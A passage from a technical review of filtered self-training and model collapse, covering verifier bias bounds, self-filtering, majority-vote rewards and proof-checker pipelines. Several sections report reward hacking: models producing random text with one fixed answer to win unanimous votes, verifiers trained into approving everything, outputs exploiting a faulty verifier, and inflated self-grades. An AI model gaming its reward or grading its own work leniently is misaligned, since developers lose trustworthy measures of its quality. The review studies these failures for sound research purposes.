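Selectivity therefore determines how fast the loop reaches the knowledge centre, but not where it ends up. The loop eventually gets there even if the filter rejects only three samples in a thousand.

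Without a filter, $T$ leaves the estimate where it is, so only the noise moves it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats unfiltered retraining as a kind of random walk, which can end nearer the truth by chance but does not do so on average. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that growing batches of purely synthetic data can keep the expected error as close to its starting level as desired, but never bring it below that level.

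For the filtered loop, let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the estimate and the knowledge centre after $k$ rounds, and let $N_i$ be the number of accepted samples per coefficient in round $i$. Yi and colleagues prove that for some constant $\rho<1$,

$$D_k\le\rho^{2k}D_0+p\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\rho^{2(k-i)+1}}{N_i}.$$

The first term is the starting distance, which shrinks toward zero. The second is the sampling noise added in each round, which later rounds shrink. With one coefficient, $\sigma=1$, $\rho=0.7$ and 100 accepted samples per round, the second term never exceeds 0.014. Without filtering, the accumulated noise has a variance of 1 after 100 rounds of the same size. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit, the second term also goes to zero and the estimate converges to $\theta_c$.

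Sheen and Zhou study the special case in which the filter is centred on the truth, so the contraction leads to the right answer. When their tolerance $\delta$ is small enough compared with the noise $\tau$ that the developer adds, each round multiplies the squared starting error by at most $\frac{2}{9}(\delta/\tau)^4$, until only sampling error remains. The slope formula agrees with this bound. The noise that passes a tight filter is almost uniform between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, with a variance of about $\delta^2/3$, so the slope is about $\frac{1}{3}(\delta/\tau)^2$. Squaring the slope gives about $\frac{1}{9}(\delta/\tau)^4$, half their bound. Yi and colleagues simplify their proof by using fixed, mutually perpendicular input directions, which split the regression into separate one-coefficient problems. The contraction does not depend on this simplification, because Sheen and Zhou prove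 it for random inputs.

All of this requires a filter that rejects errors on both sides. Yi and colleagues also prove that if the interval has only an upper limit, the estimate reaches arbitrarily low values, because every rejection moves it further down. By analogy, if a developer repeatedly discards answers that are too long but never ones that are too short, the model's answers should keep getting shorter.

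### A gain that reverses

In a simplified example without sampling noise, the true value is 0, the knowledge centre is 0.2, and the first estimate is −0.5. Each round multiplies the estimate's distance from the centre by 0.7, which is roughly the effect of a filter with a tolerance of 1.8 standard deviations.

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth | Share of its samples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
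| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 86% |
| 1 | −0.29 | 0.29 | 89% |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 91% |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 93% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 93% |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 93% |

The error falls for four rounds and then rises, because the estimate passes the truth on its way to the centre. The final error is about six times the lowest one, but less than half the initial error. This pattern depends on the starting point. From 0.5, on the other side of the centre from the truth, the estimate would run 0.41, 0.35, 0.30 and so on down to 0.2, so the error would fall and level off without rising again. From 0.1, which is already closer to the truth than the centre is, every round would increase the error.

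A developer would want to stop at round four but cannot identify that round from measurements inside the loop. The share of samples the filter accepts rises from start to finish, so the model appears to keep improving. To find the turning point, the developer needs real data that has not passed through the filter.

In this example, a developer with enough real data to choose the best round would not need the loop. The round with the lowest squared error on a real sample is the one whose estimate is closest to that sample's mean, and the developer could simply use the mean. For large models, however, a thousand held-out examples can be enough to rank forty versions of a model but are far too few to train one.

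The held-out data also has to be separate from the questions used in the loop. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) tests this with models that answer questions about images and train on their own answers, judged by a verifier. On MMMU, a benchmark of such questions, accuracy on the questions used for training rose in five of six configurations, by 3.5 points on average across all six. On held-out questions, it rose in only two and fell by 1.4 points on average. A developer who looked only at scores on the training questions would have kept training. The experiment uses preference training, not filtering, so it supports the advice about measurement more than the theory of the knowledge centre.

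### The digit experiment

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a variational autoencoder, a simple type of image generator, on 500 real images. They trained a second network, the verifier, to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most likely to be real, and retrained the generator on them. Selecting within each digit prevented the easiest digits from dominating the training set.

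They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, a trained image-recognition network converts every image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features for real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower score is better, and both unrealistic images and a lack of variety can raise it. Because the standard recognition network wasn't designed for handwriting, Yi and colleagues repeated the measurement with a network trained on digits and reached the same conclusions.

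With the strongest verifier, FID improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without filtering, quality became much worse. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, an early plateau or a decline.

The strongest verifier had trained on the 60,000 real images. The generator trained directly on only 500 of them, but the verifier's selections passed on information from the rest. A developer who had all those images could have trained a better generator on them with far less work. The experiment is more relevant where the developer cannot train on the verifier's knowledge, such as when the verifier is a human expert. Even then, a loop that keeps 20,000 images a round at a 10% acceptance rate requires the verifier to score 200,000 a round, or eight million over 40 rounds.

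When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved FID, although it still prevented the severe decline seen in the unfiltered loop. This fits the theory, since the verifier had no information left to add.

In a supplementary run of 50 rounds, Yi and colleagues measured the negative evidence lower bound, a loss that is lower when the generator assigns more probability to real test images. The loss fell until about rounds 10 to 15, then rose and ended near 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. They also tried increasing the batch size by 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images each round. The early gains came sooner with larger batches, but all three runs ended at about the same value, as one would expect if the verifier sets the limit.

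This is the clearest reversal in their experiments with real data, and it makes the advice about stopping harder to apply because the best round depends on the measure. While the loss was getting worse, FID kept improving and the digits became sharper. The verifier favored realistic-looking digits and, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge, rejected too many of the shapes that were hard for the generator to draw. A developer therefore has to choose a measure before deciding when to stop. One who wanted to cover all the ways people write digits would have stopped by round 15 rather than continuing for sharper digits.

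### Fifteen rounds of news summaries

For text, Yi and colleagues extended Feng and colleagues' single-round summarisation test to 15 rounds, using a much smaller language model, SmolLM2-135M. In each round they applied the same oracle filter, keeping the 12.5% of summaries with the highest word overlap (Rouge-1) with the human-written ones. Test scores rose over the early rounds and then stabilised, whereas without filtering they fluctuated around their starting level.

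The experiment shows that gains can continue beyond the first round, but it is a weak test of the rest of the theory. As in the original test, the verifier drew on eight times as many human summaries as the model had first trained on. The filter and the final test both used Rouge-1. If this measure undervalues good summaries that use different words from the reference, a model that drifted towards copying the reference's wording would appear to improve. The unfiltered model did not deteriorate, so the experiment provides little evidence that filtering prevented a collapse.

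### How far the conclusion extends

The proof assumes that one set of coefficients is correct. For language there may be no single true model, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge, and their measure of error combines quality and variety into one distance. Their regression model also fixes the noise level in advance, so it cannot show the loss of variety that worries many researchers. If the filter is a mechanical check of final answers, the knowledge centre may not be a single point, because many different models could pass every time. Once every output passes, the filter no longer steers training. Anything the check doesn't cover, such as the style of the explanation, can then drift as it would without a filter.

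The result also depends on leaving real data out of later rounds. Suppose each new training set in the simplified example includes fresh, unfiltered real data, enough for the average of that data to be accurate. If real data makes up 10% of the set, the estimate settles at 0.15 instead of 0.20, and if it makes up 30%, the estimate settles at 0.08. The loop ends at the knowledge centre when the verifier is the only source of outside information, and adding real data moves the end point towards the truth.

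*Grounded Scaling*, a position paper from Alibaba (Ding and Wang, 2026), states the pessimistic conclusion more generally. It argues that verification changes what a model collapses towards but doesn't prevent the collapse. A model trained on its own unfiltered output drifts towards imitating itself, and one trained on verified output drifts towards imitating the verifier. Ding and Wang consider the second outcome preferable because developers can measure a verifier's error externally, on a held-out set of difficult cases.

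Their supporting bound compares the average reward under the verifier's distribution of outcomes, $V$, with the average under the true one, $V^\star$. If the reward always lies between $-C$ and $C$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $V$ from $V^\star$ (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_V[R]-\mathbb{E}_{V^\star}[R]\right|\le C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

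With $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the verifier's estimate of the average reward can be off by up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bound limits this error, but it does not prove that training converges on the outputs the verifier scores highest. Ding and Wang assert that separately. The bound also requires the divergence to stay below $\varepsilon$ as the model changes, which is doubtful because training may lead the model to produce exactly the outputs that the verifier misjudges.

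The regression result supports a milder version of their claim. Yi and colleagues define collapse as a long-run error above the starting error. In the simplified example, the error starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.2, so the model is still wrong but has not collapsed. Whether a biased verifier makes the model worse depends on how good the model was to begin with.

### Growing the sample and updating the verifier

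Developers can also change the number of verified samples from round to round. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a fixed budget for generation and training across rounds. In its theoretical analysis, training with a constant amount per round will, with high probability, fail to converge, while exponential growth has clear advantages. In tests on image denoising and mathematical reasoning, growing schedules consistently beat constant ones, and exponential growth often gave the steadiest results.

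The bound from Yi and colleagues suggests that this is because later rounds shrink the noise from earlier ones, so an extra sample reduces the final noise more in a late round than in an early one. For a fixed total number of accepted samples, the noise term is smallest when each round is $1/\rho$ times as large as the one before, or about 1.4 times when $\rho=0.7$. This brings the estimate closer to the knowledge centre without using more accepted samples, but it doesn't reduce the verifier's bias.

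*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes a different loop, in which the model's pipeline generates a large pool of questions, selects those that target the model's current weaknesses, and sends them to a strong labeller for answers. All the verified data accumulates, but each new model starts from the same base model instead of its predecessor, so errors in one model's weights do not pass directly to the next. Systematic errors by the labeller would still accumulate, since every version learns from its answers.

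Reducing the bias itself requires using a better verifier for at least part of the training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests this in reinforcement learning by alternating a verifier that makes systematic errors with an exact one. When the faulty verifier alone would have made progress level off too early, using the exact one in every tenth step removed most of the harm. When the faulty verifier would have caused a collapse, using the exact one in every tenth step only slightly slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty verifier, alongside correct reasoning. An occasional exact check can therefore be enough for mild faults, but a developer has to know which kind of fault the verifier has before deciding how often to use one.

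Updating the verifier along with the model would move the knowledge centre, though not necessarily towards the truth. *CoVerRL* (2026) studies a model that writes and checks answers, with the majority answer standing in for the correct one. When the researchers left the verifier out of training, its feedback barely improved the model's answers. When they combined earlier training methods without balancing the examples of right and wrong answers, the verifier came to reject everything, and the accuracy of the final answers fell from about 45% to almost zero. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports the opposite failure in a model that uses the same weights for writing and checking. The verifier came to approve nearly everything, and after 400 training steps the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, had dropped by about 19 points, well below where it started. With shared weights, training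 can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the verifier more lenient.

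## Filters that rely on the model's own judgement

An outside verifier costs money, and for some questions no reliable one exists. A developer can instead let the model filter its own output, for example by keeping the answers it assigns the highest probability or produces most often. Researchers disagree about whether repeatedly training a model on output filtered this way can remain stable, let alone improve the model.

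### The information argument

Li and colleagues base their claim that a loop needs outside information on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that no computation on data can add information about the source of the data. Let $X$ stand for what the model should learn, such as which answers are correct, and $Z_t$ for the model after $t$ rounds. The argument has three premises:

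- The model's new outputs depend only on $Z_t$ and random numbers.
- The filter's verdicts also depend only on $Z_t$ and random numbers, because the filter is the model.
- The random numbers have nothing to do with $X$.

Since the next model learns only from the filtered outputs, it follows that

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the filter also uses an outside signal $S$, the limit rises to $I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$. The added term is what the signal reveals about $X$ beyond what the model already contains.

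The inequality limits the model's information about $X$, but its accuracy can still improve. Suppose a model gets each question right in 60% of its attempts. A developer who samples many answers to each question and trains the model on the most common one could raise its accuracy to nearly 100%. This adds no information about $X$, because anyone with the original model could have worked out the same answers.

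Li and colleagues go further and predict that a closed loop will collapse. The inequality alone doesn't show this, since it allows the information to stay constant. They attribute the loss to finite samples and training errors, which could be small or could affect things that no test measures.

The premises are also false more often than developers may notice. People usually write the questions, set the filter's threshold and decide when to stop, and each of these choices can bring in outside information.

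A frozen copy of the first model is an intermediate case. Li and colleagues count frozen judges as outside signals, and such a copy can halt a decline and restore knowledge that later versions have lost. But everything in the loop still derives from the first model, so no later version can contain more information about $X$ than the first one did.

### Why judging can be easier than generating

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training creates no information, but argue that it can still help because a model may contain knowledge that is hard to extract in a first answer.

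A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Computing the probability it gives a finished answer is easy, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient method is known. Suppose a model begins an answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it chooses evenly among three continuations, and after "B" it always continues the same way. Picking the most likely token at each step produces an answer with a probability of 20%, while the answer that begins with "B" has a probability of 40%.

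Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for any training that shifts a model towards answers with a high self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. Their main example is the log-probability of the whole answer,

$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the original model. The developer draws several answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and trains on the kept answers. In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the best of 50 answers this way often beat picking the likeliest token at each step. For some of these combinations, Huang and colleagues also trained on the selected answers, which improved performance significantly.

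Their theory requires the first model to give the best answer reasonably often, since otherwise that answer rarely appears among the samples. A reinforcement-learning version that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement. The method also assumes that probable answers tend to be good ones, and how well this holds varies from task to task. When Huang and colleagues sampled a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on competition mathematics, its correct answers had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Llama-2 also fits the assumption, since it successfully selected among its own news summaries, but the eigenvalue model of Feng and colleagues does not, because its probabilities failed to identify its correct candidates.

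### How large the gap is, and how long it lasts

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model can gain from its own judgement. Their generation–verification gap is the average quality of a generator's outputs after filtering, minus the average quality before:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w(\hat u_g)])-J(f).$$

Here $f$ is the generator, $g$ the verifier, $J$ the average quality, $\hat u_g$ the verifier's scores, and $w$ the rule that turns the scores into weights, such as 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a rejected one. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its filter keeps 80% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 480 correct and 240 wrong, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. The gap is positive whenever the filter keeps a larger share of the correct answers than of the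 wrong ones.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had the models judge them. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models that reasoned before giving a score, the gap, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew with the computation used in the original training. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger for larger judges and smaller for larger generators, whose mistakes were harder to spot.

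The gap nearly disappears for factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than 0.3 points. A model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either. A task that is easy to check in principle can also be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but on 4×4 puzzles only the largest models could use this advantage. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B from 9% correct to 26%, while the 7B version stayed at 2%.

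The gap closes over repeated rounds. For Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on school mathematics, it fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. It disappeared after one round with a simpler method that used only the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". Over the rounds, the models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Some of the early improvement was superficial. The 7B and 14B models gained more in the first round than the gap allowed because they learned to put answers in the required format.

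Even this experiment used outside information. Each prompt included four worked examples, and Song and colleagues reported results at the filter thresholds that gave the largest gaps. Finding those thresholds required an answer key. They note that a developer could set the threshold on a small model and reuse it on a larger one of the same kind, but setting it would still require answers.

Combining several kinds of judgement helped somewhat. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65 points.

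### Confidence and perplexity filters

The simplest self-filters keep outputs the model gives high probability. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, analyse a model that filters its outputs by its own confidence scores. They prove that errors grow exponentially without either enough real data or such a filter, and that the filter alone can prevent collapse even when every model after the first trains only on synthetic data. This doesn't conflict with the information argument, because a model needs no new information to stay at the same level.

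But the guarantee can't extend to every confidence score. In the normal distribution example again, suppose each round keeps only the values within two standard deviations of the current mean, the ones the model considers most likely. This removes only 5% of the values but reduces the variance to 77% of its previous level. The next model is narrower, so its filter is narrower too, and after ten rounds only 8% of the original variance remains. Larger samples don't help, because the loss comes from the filter rather than chance.

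The result depends on the filter moving with the model. If the developer fixes the interval around the first model's mean, the filter pulls later estimates back towards that mean, as in the analysis by Yi and colleagues. Variance also shrinks more slowly, because nearly every value soon lies inside the interval. The first model, including its errors, then becomes the knowledge centre.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested a filter that changes as the model changes. They used language models of realistic size, the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2, an open model with public training data. In each round, the current model generated one billion tokens of text and then trained on them. In some runs, the model wrote freely. In others, it continued from 3 or 64 tokens of real text, so every sample included a little real data. The table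 gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Real text at the start of each sample | 7B after three rounds (59.9 at the start) | 13B after three rounds (65.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| 3 tokens | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| 64 tokens | 59.0 | 63.6 |

No setting improved the average in any round. Perplexity on the original training text got worse in 17 of the 18 measurements. The longer real openings reduced the loss for the 7B model but made no difference to the 13B model.

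Nakamura and colleagues had the 7B model write three billion tokens without real openings and compute the perplexity of each text. They then sorted the texts into thirds by perplexity and trained a separate copy of the model on each third. After one round, the copies trained on the low-, middle- and high-perplexity thirds scored 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 without a filter. These differences are too small to rank the filters, especially since what appears to be the same unfiltered setting scored 59.7 elsewhere in the paper. All three filtered copies also had slightly worse perplexity on the original text than the unfiltered one. The filter ran for only one round on one model, so the experiment does not show whether filtering would have slowed the decline over three rounds.

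To rule out a fault in the training settings, they repeated the first round with a billion tokens of real text. The 7B model improved to 60.6 on the mixture that OLMo-2's developers had used for later training. The 13B model stayed at 65.3 on that mixture and scored 65.1 on the original one, compared with 64.5 on its own text. For the larger model, then, real text prevented a loss but brought no gain, and the lack of improvement in the self-trained version is less telling than the decline. (The 7B model's reported 66.3 on the original mixture is probably an error, since its perplexity matches the other control to three decimal places.)

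Nakamura and colleagues also looked for the cause and found no consistent relationship between the variety of the generated text and the scores. Quality seemed more important. When GPT-4o compared unprompted text from the 7B model with the original training text, it chose the original in 86% of cases after one round and in 98% after three.

They conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, it is probably because people "inject external intelligence" into the pipeline. They inferred this without testing an outside verifier. Their loop also had the model produce general text, rather than work on a task where judging might be easier than generating. The study is good evidence against the simplest form of self-training, but it provides little evidence about the cases where Song and colleagues found a gap.

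### Filters that contain real data

Some filters that need no outside judge during the loop owe their judgement to real data collected beforehand. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, propose one for diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. Inside such a model, each image corresponds to a list of features, its latent representation. In a loop of six generations on handwritten digits and on faces, the features of different classes of image became more entangled with each generation. Cai and colleagues measured this by

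$$\text{OLE}=\sum_c\|M_c\|_*-\|M\|_*,$$

where $M_c$ holds the features of the images in class $c$, $M$ those of all the images, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The measure is zero when the classes occupy perpendicular directions in feature space, and it grew in each generation.

It applies to batches of images, though, and a batch that mixes real and synthetic images gives too weak a signal for filtering. Cai and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise the class of a real image from its features, and they discard images for which the classifier has low confidence. In their tests, this worked better than existing methods on several datasets, without human labels or a growing training set. The method needs no new real data, but it relies heavily on the existing real data. The first generator, trained only on real images, computes the features, and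 the classifier was also trained on real images. Both stay fixed, so the filter preserves some information from the real images even after later generators have drifted away from them.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a filter to pull the estimate back directly. People or a machine first label some samples as good or bad. A small neural network then learns to give each sample a weight, with two goals: to agree with the labels, and to bring the new estimate closer to the one computed from the good samples alone. If $e$ is the distance from that reference before filtering and $e'$ the distance afterwards, the second goal is

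$$e'^\top P e'\le(1-c(e))\,e^\top P e,$$

where $P$ is a fixed matrix that weights the different parameters and $c(e)$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull. The outside information enters through the labels. The estimate from the good samples serves as the knowledge centre, so if the labels are skewed, the loop learns the skew.

Han and colleagues' proof assumes that the sampling noise shrinks to zero over the rounds, which they justify by letting the sample size grow. The theorem therefore supports slower growth than an unfiltered loop needs, but not their claim that the filter removes the need for growth. The bound from Yi and colleagues suggests that with a constant sample size, the error would stay limited but not vanish.

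### Majority vote as a reward

For questions with short answers, a developer can treat the model's most common answer as correct. *TTRL* is the best-known version of this idea. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers each unlabelled test question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards every answer that matches the majority:

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is the most common one}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

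The reward measures agreement, so it is useful only to the extent that agreement goes with correctness. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote of five samples picks the wrong answer in 32% of cases, and a vote of 101 samples in only about 2%. But if the model is right 40% of the time, the larger vote picks the wrong answer in about 98% of cases. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to chance in sampling from errors that occur because the model's true majority answer is wrong. More samples, or more cautious updates on close votes, can reduce the chance errors. Without outside supervision, a developer generally can't tell when the true majority is wrong, so the paper's method addresses only the chance errors. It matched or beat the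 best earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the likeliest answer to 1, whether or not the answer is right. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model's accuracy would therefore reach that of its original majority vote and stop there. In real models, training on one question also affects answers to others, which can help or harm. *TTRL* reports models that ended up more accurate than their original majority votes, nearly matching models trained on the true answers, but other experiments ended in collapse.

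The most detailed of these come from Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems, using 32 answers per question in the vote, and tested it on other problems. For all three training sets, its peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy. After training on two of them, it matched a model trained with the true answers. On the hardest set, DAPO (about 17,400 problems), it reached about 75% of that model's final performance after 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated badly, while the other model kept improving. Longer training on one of the easier sets also led to a collapse.

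During the collapse the reward suddenly rose. The model had learned to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question, which guarantees a unanimous vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model trained on science problems. In each, the model worked out the correct result but gave 0 as its final answer, and received full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority voting led to a sharp decline in all three models tested, while a variant that also used rephrased questions remained stable.

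Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a held-out 1% of DAPO. This worked because accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same time, but it requires true answers to the held-out problems. The second was to let the original model vote once and keep its answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, so constantly updating the labels had added instability without much benefit. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, so the model kept improving over three passes through the data and did about as well as a model trained with true answers on the full set. It worked even when they chose the easy problems by how often the model agreed with itself, without an answer key. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly accepts a majority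 answer as correct only when the agreement is strong, and it also trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong.

Training on small sets of questions seems safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a single competition, its repeated attempts at nearly every problem soon gave the same answer. The answers still differed from problem to problem, and accuracy held up. Once all 32 answers to a problem agree, they get the same reward, so the model has nothing more to learn from that problem. However, the improvement over taking the majority vote of the original model's answers was small.

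These methods use no true answers during training, except for early stopping. But people chose the problems, and the models may have been trained on some of them before. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that gains in such training can come from contamination (test problems in the earlier training data) or from rewards unrelated to correctness. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when training without labels works. The evidence so far supports training briefly by majority vote on questions the model mostly gets right, with a labelled sample to detect the collapse.

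### When the model grades itself

A model can also judge its answers in words or scores, which lets it filter text that has no single correct answer. This adds another bias, a preference for its own work. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this self-bias as the average difference between a model's scores for its own outputs and the true scores. It tested self-refinement, where a model criticises and rewrites its own output and accepts a rewrite only if it scores higher than the previous version by the model's own judgement. For translations from Yoruba to English, a graduate student rated 50 examples before and after ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0. The bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Google's Gemini, while the translations did not measurably improve.

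These models are now old, and Xu and colleagues did not train any models. Part of the increase would occur even if the judge did not favour its own output, because accepting only higher-scoring rewrites also selects those scored too high by mistake. The bias was smaller in larger models and when models received accurate outside feedback. Later in 2024, Song and colleagues found that models most often gave their own answers 10 out of 10. Many of these models could still filter their answers usefully, because a filter that keeps the best tenth depends on how the answers rank, not on how high the scores are. Inflated scores do more harm when the filter has a fixed pass mark, or when training can inflate them further.

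In *Soft-SVeRL*, training inflated the model's verdicts on its own answers until it approved nearly everything. Its reward was the share of checklist items that it judged its answer to meet. *Soft-SVeRL* calls the result always-yes collapse and attributes it both to the weights shared between writing and judging and to the model's tendency to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it produces most easily.

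Their remedy has the model judge each item several times, which reduces noise. The model also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, and on its own recent answers when its repeated verdicts mostly agree. A penalty makes it less likely to vote yes on answers that failed overall but received some yes votes. The table compares the outcome with other judges on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Every run used checklists written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, except the last, which checked the true requirements directly.

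| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, with the best safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Exact rule-based check | 200 | 87.2% |

The frozen copy produced neither a collapse nor a gain, even with the other model's checklists. The run with safeguards gained three points, but it used labelled examples, so it is not evidence that a model can improve by its own judgement alone. It also lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so it does not show whether the safeguards would hold for longer. The two separate judges, with no labelled examples and no further training, produced gains of 8.5 and 10 points.

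## Programs, simulators and answer keys as outside checks

Mechanical checks depend least on the model being trained. Unit tests run a generated program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. With an answer key, a short program can compare the model's final answer to the known one. A physics simulator can compute whether a body could move the way a generated animation shows. These checks stay the same when the model changes, so they can't drift along with it as a self-grading model does. But people still have to write the tests, the answers and the simulator, and the reliability of the checks depends on how well they do it.

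A developer can use a check to discard failed samples, to repair them, or to reward passes during reinforcement learning.

### Discarding failures: a pipeline from start to finish

Rejection sampling on checkable tasks goes back to STaR (2022), in which a model wrote out its reasoning for questions with known answers and then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When it got a question wrong, it received the correct answer as a hint and tried again. ReST-EM (2023) dropped the hints and drew many samples per question over several rounds. In theorem proving, the same loop is called expert iteration, and *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) is an early example.

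Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, give numbers for almost every step of such a loop. Their model writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a mechanical proof checker. They started with 928,000 mathematics problems in ordinary language and used two models to translate them into Lean, each producing eight versions of every problem. They kept a version if it compiled and a general language model rated it a match for the original in at least two of four checks. For each problem, they then picked one surviving version at random from each translation model. This gave two formal statements for 760,000 problems, one for 123,000 and none for 45,000. Adding 140,000 statements from Lean Workbook, an existing collection, brought the total to 1.78 million.

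An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, then wrote 16 proofs for each statement. Lean checked them all, and Lin and colleagues kept one correct proof per statement, chosen at random, so at most one proof in 16 entered the training set. They trained a base model on these proofs, used the result to attempt the statements again, added the new proofs to the old, and went back to the same base model for the next round. They also enlarged the set of statements along the way:

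| Round | Statements | Statements with a proof | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140,000 | 20,600 | 15% |
| 1 | 280,000 | 93,000 | 33% |
| 3 | 410,000 | 185,600 | 45% |
| 4 | 1.02 million | 451,200 | 44% |
| 6 | 1.02 million | 471,000 | 46% |
| 7 | 1.78 million | 916,500 | 51% |
| 9 | 1.78 million | 958,500 | 54% |

Most of the growth came from new statements. Between rounds 4 and 6, and again between rounds 7 and 9, the set of statements stayed the same and the number of proofs rose by only 4 to 5%. In Lean Workbook, which never changed, the number of solved statements rose from 20,600 to 30,300. Part of that increase must come from repeated attempts, since the model tried each unsolved statement 16 more times every round.

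For the full set, generating the proofs took six hours on 64 GPUs and checking them took ten hours on 8,000 processors. One pass of training took 12 hours on four GPUs. Most of the computing therefore went into generating and checking proofs, nearly all of which the developer threw away.

On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, the finished model solved 57.6% within 32 attempts. The DeepSeek prover that had supplied the first proofs solved 50.0%, so the loop did more than copy that prover. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the filter, because the two provers also trained on different problems, and Lin and colleagues found that training on more statements reliably gave a better prover.

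Developers now apply the same method to long computer tasks. In *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks through each of three software tools, and 40,820 of the 159,000 runs, about a quarter, passed every unit test. A different model then trained on the filtered runs. This avoids the problems of a model training on its own output, but it needs a capable teacher model.

### Repairing samples

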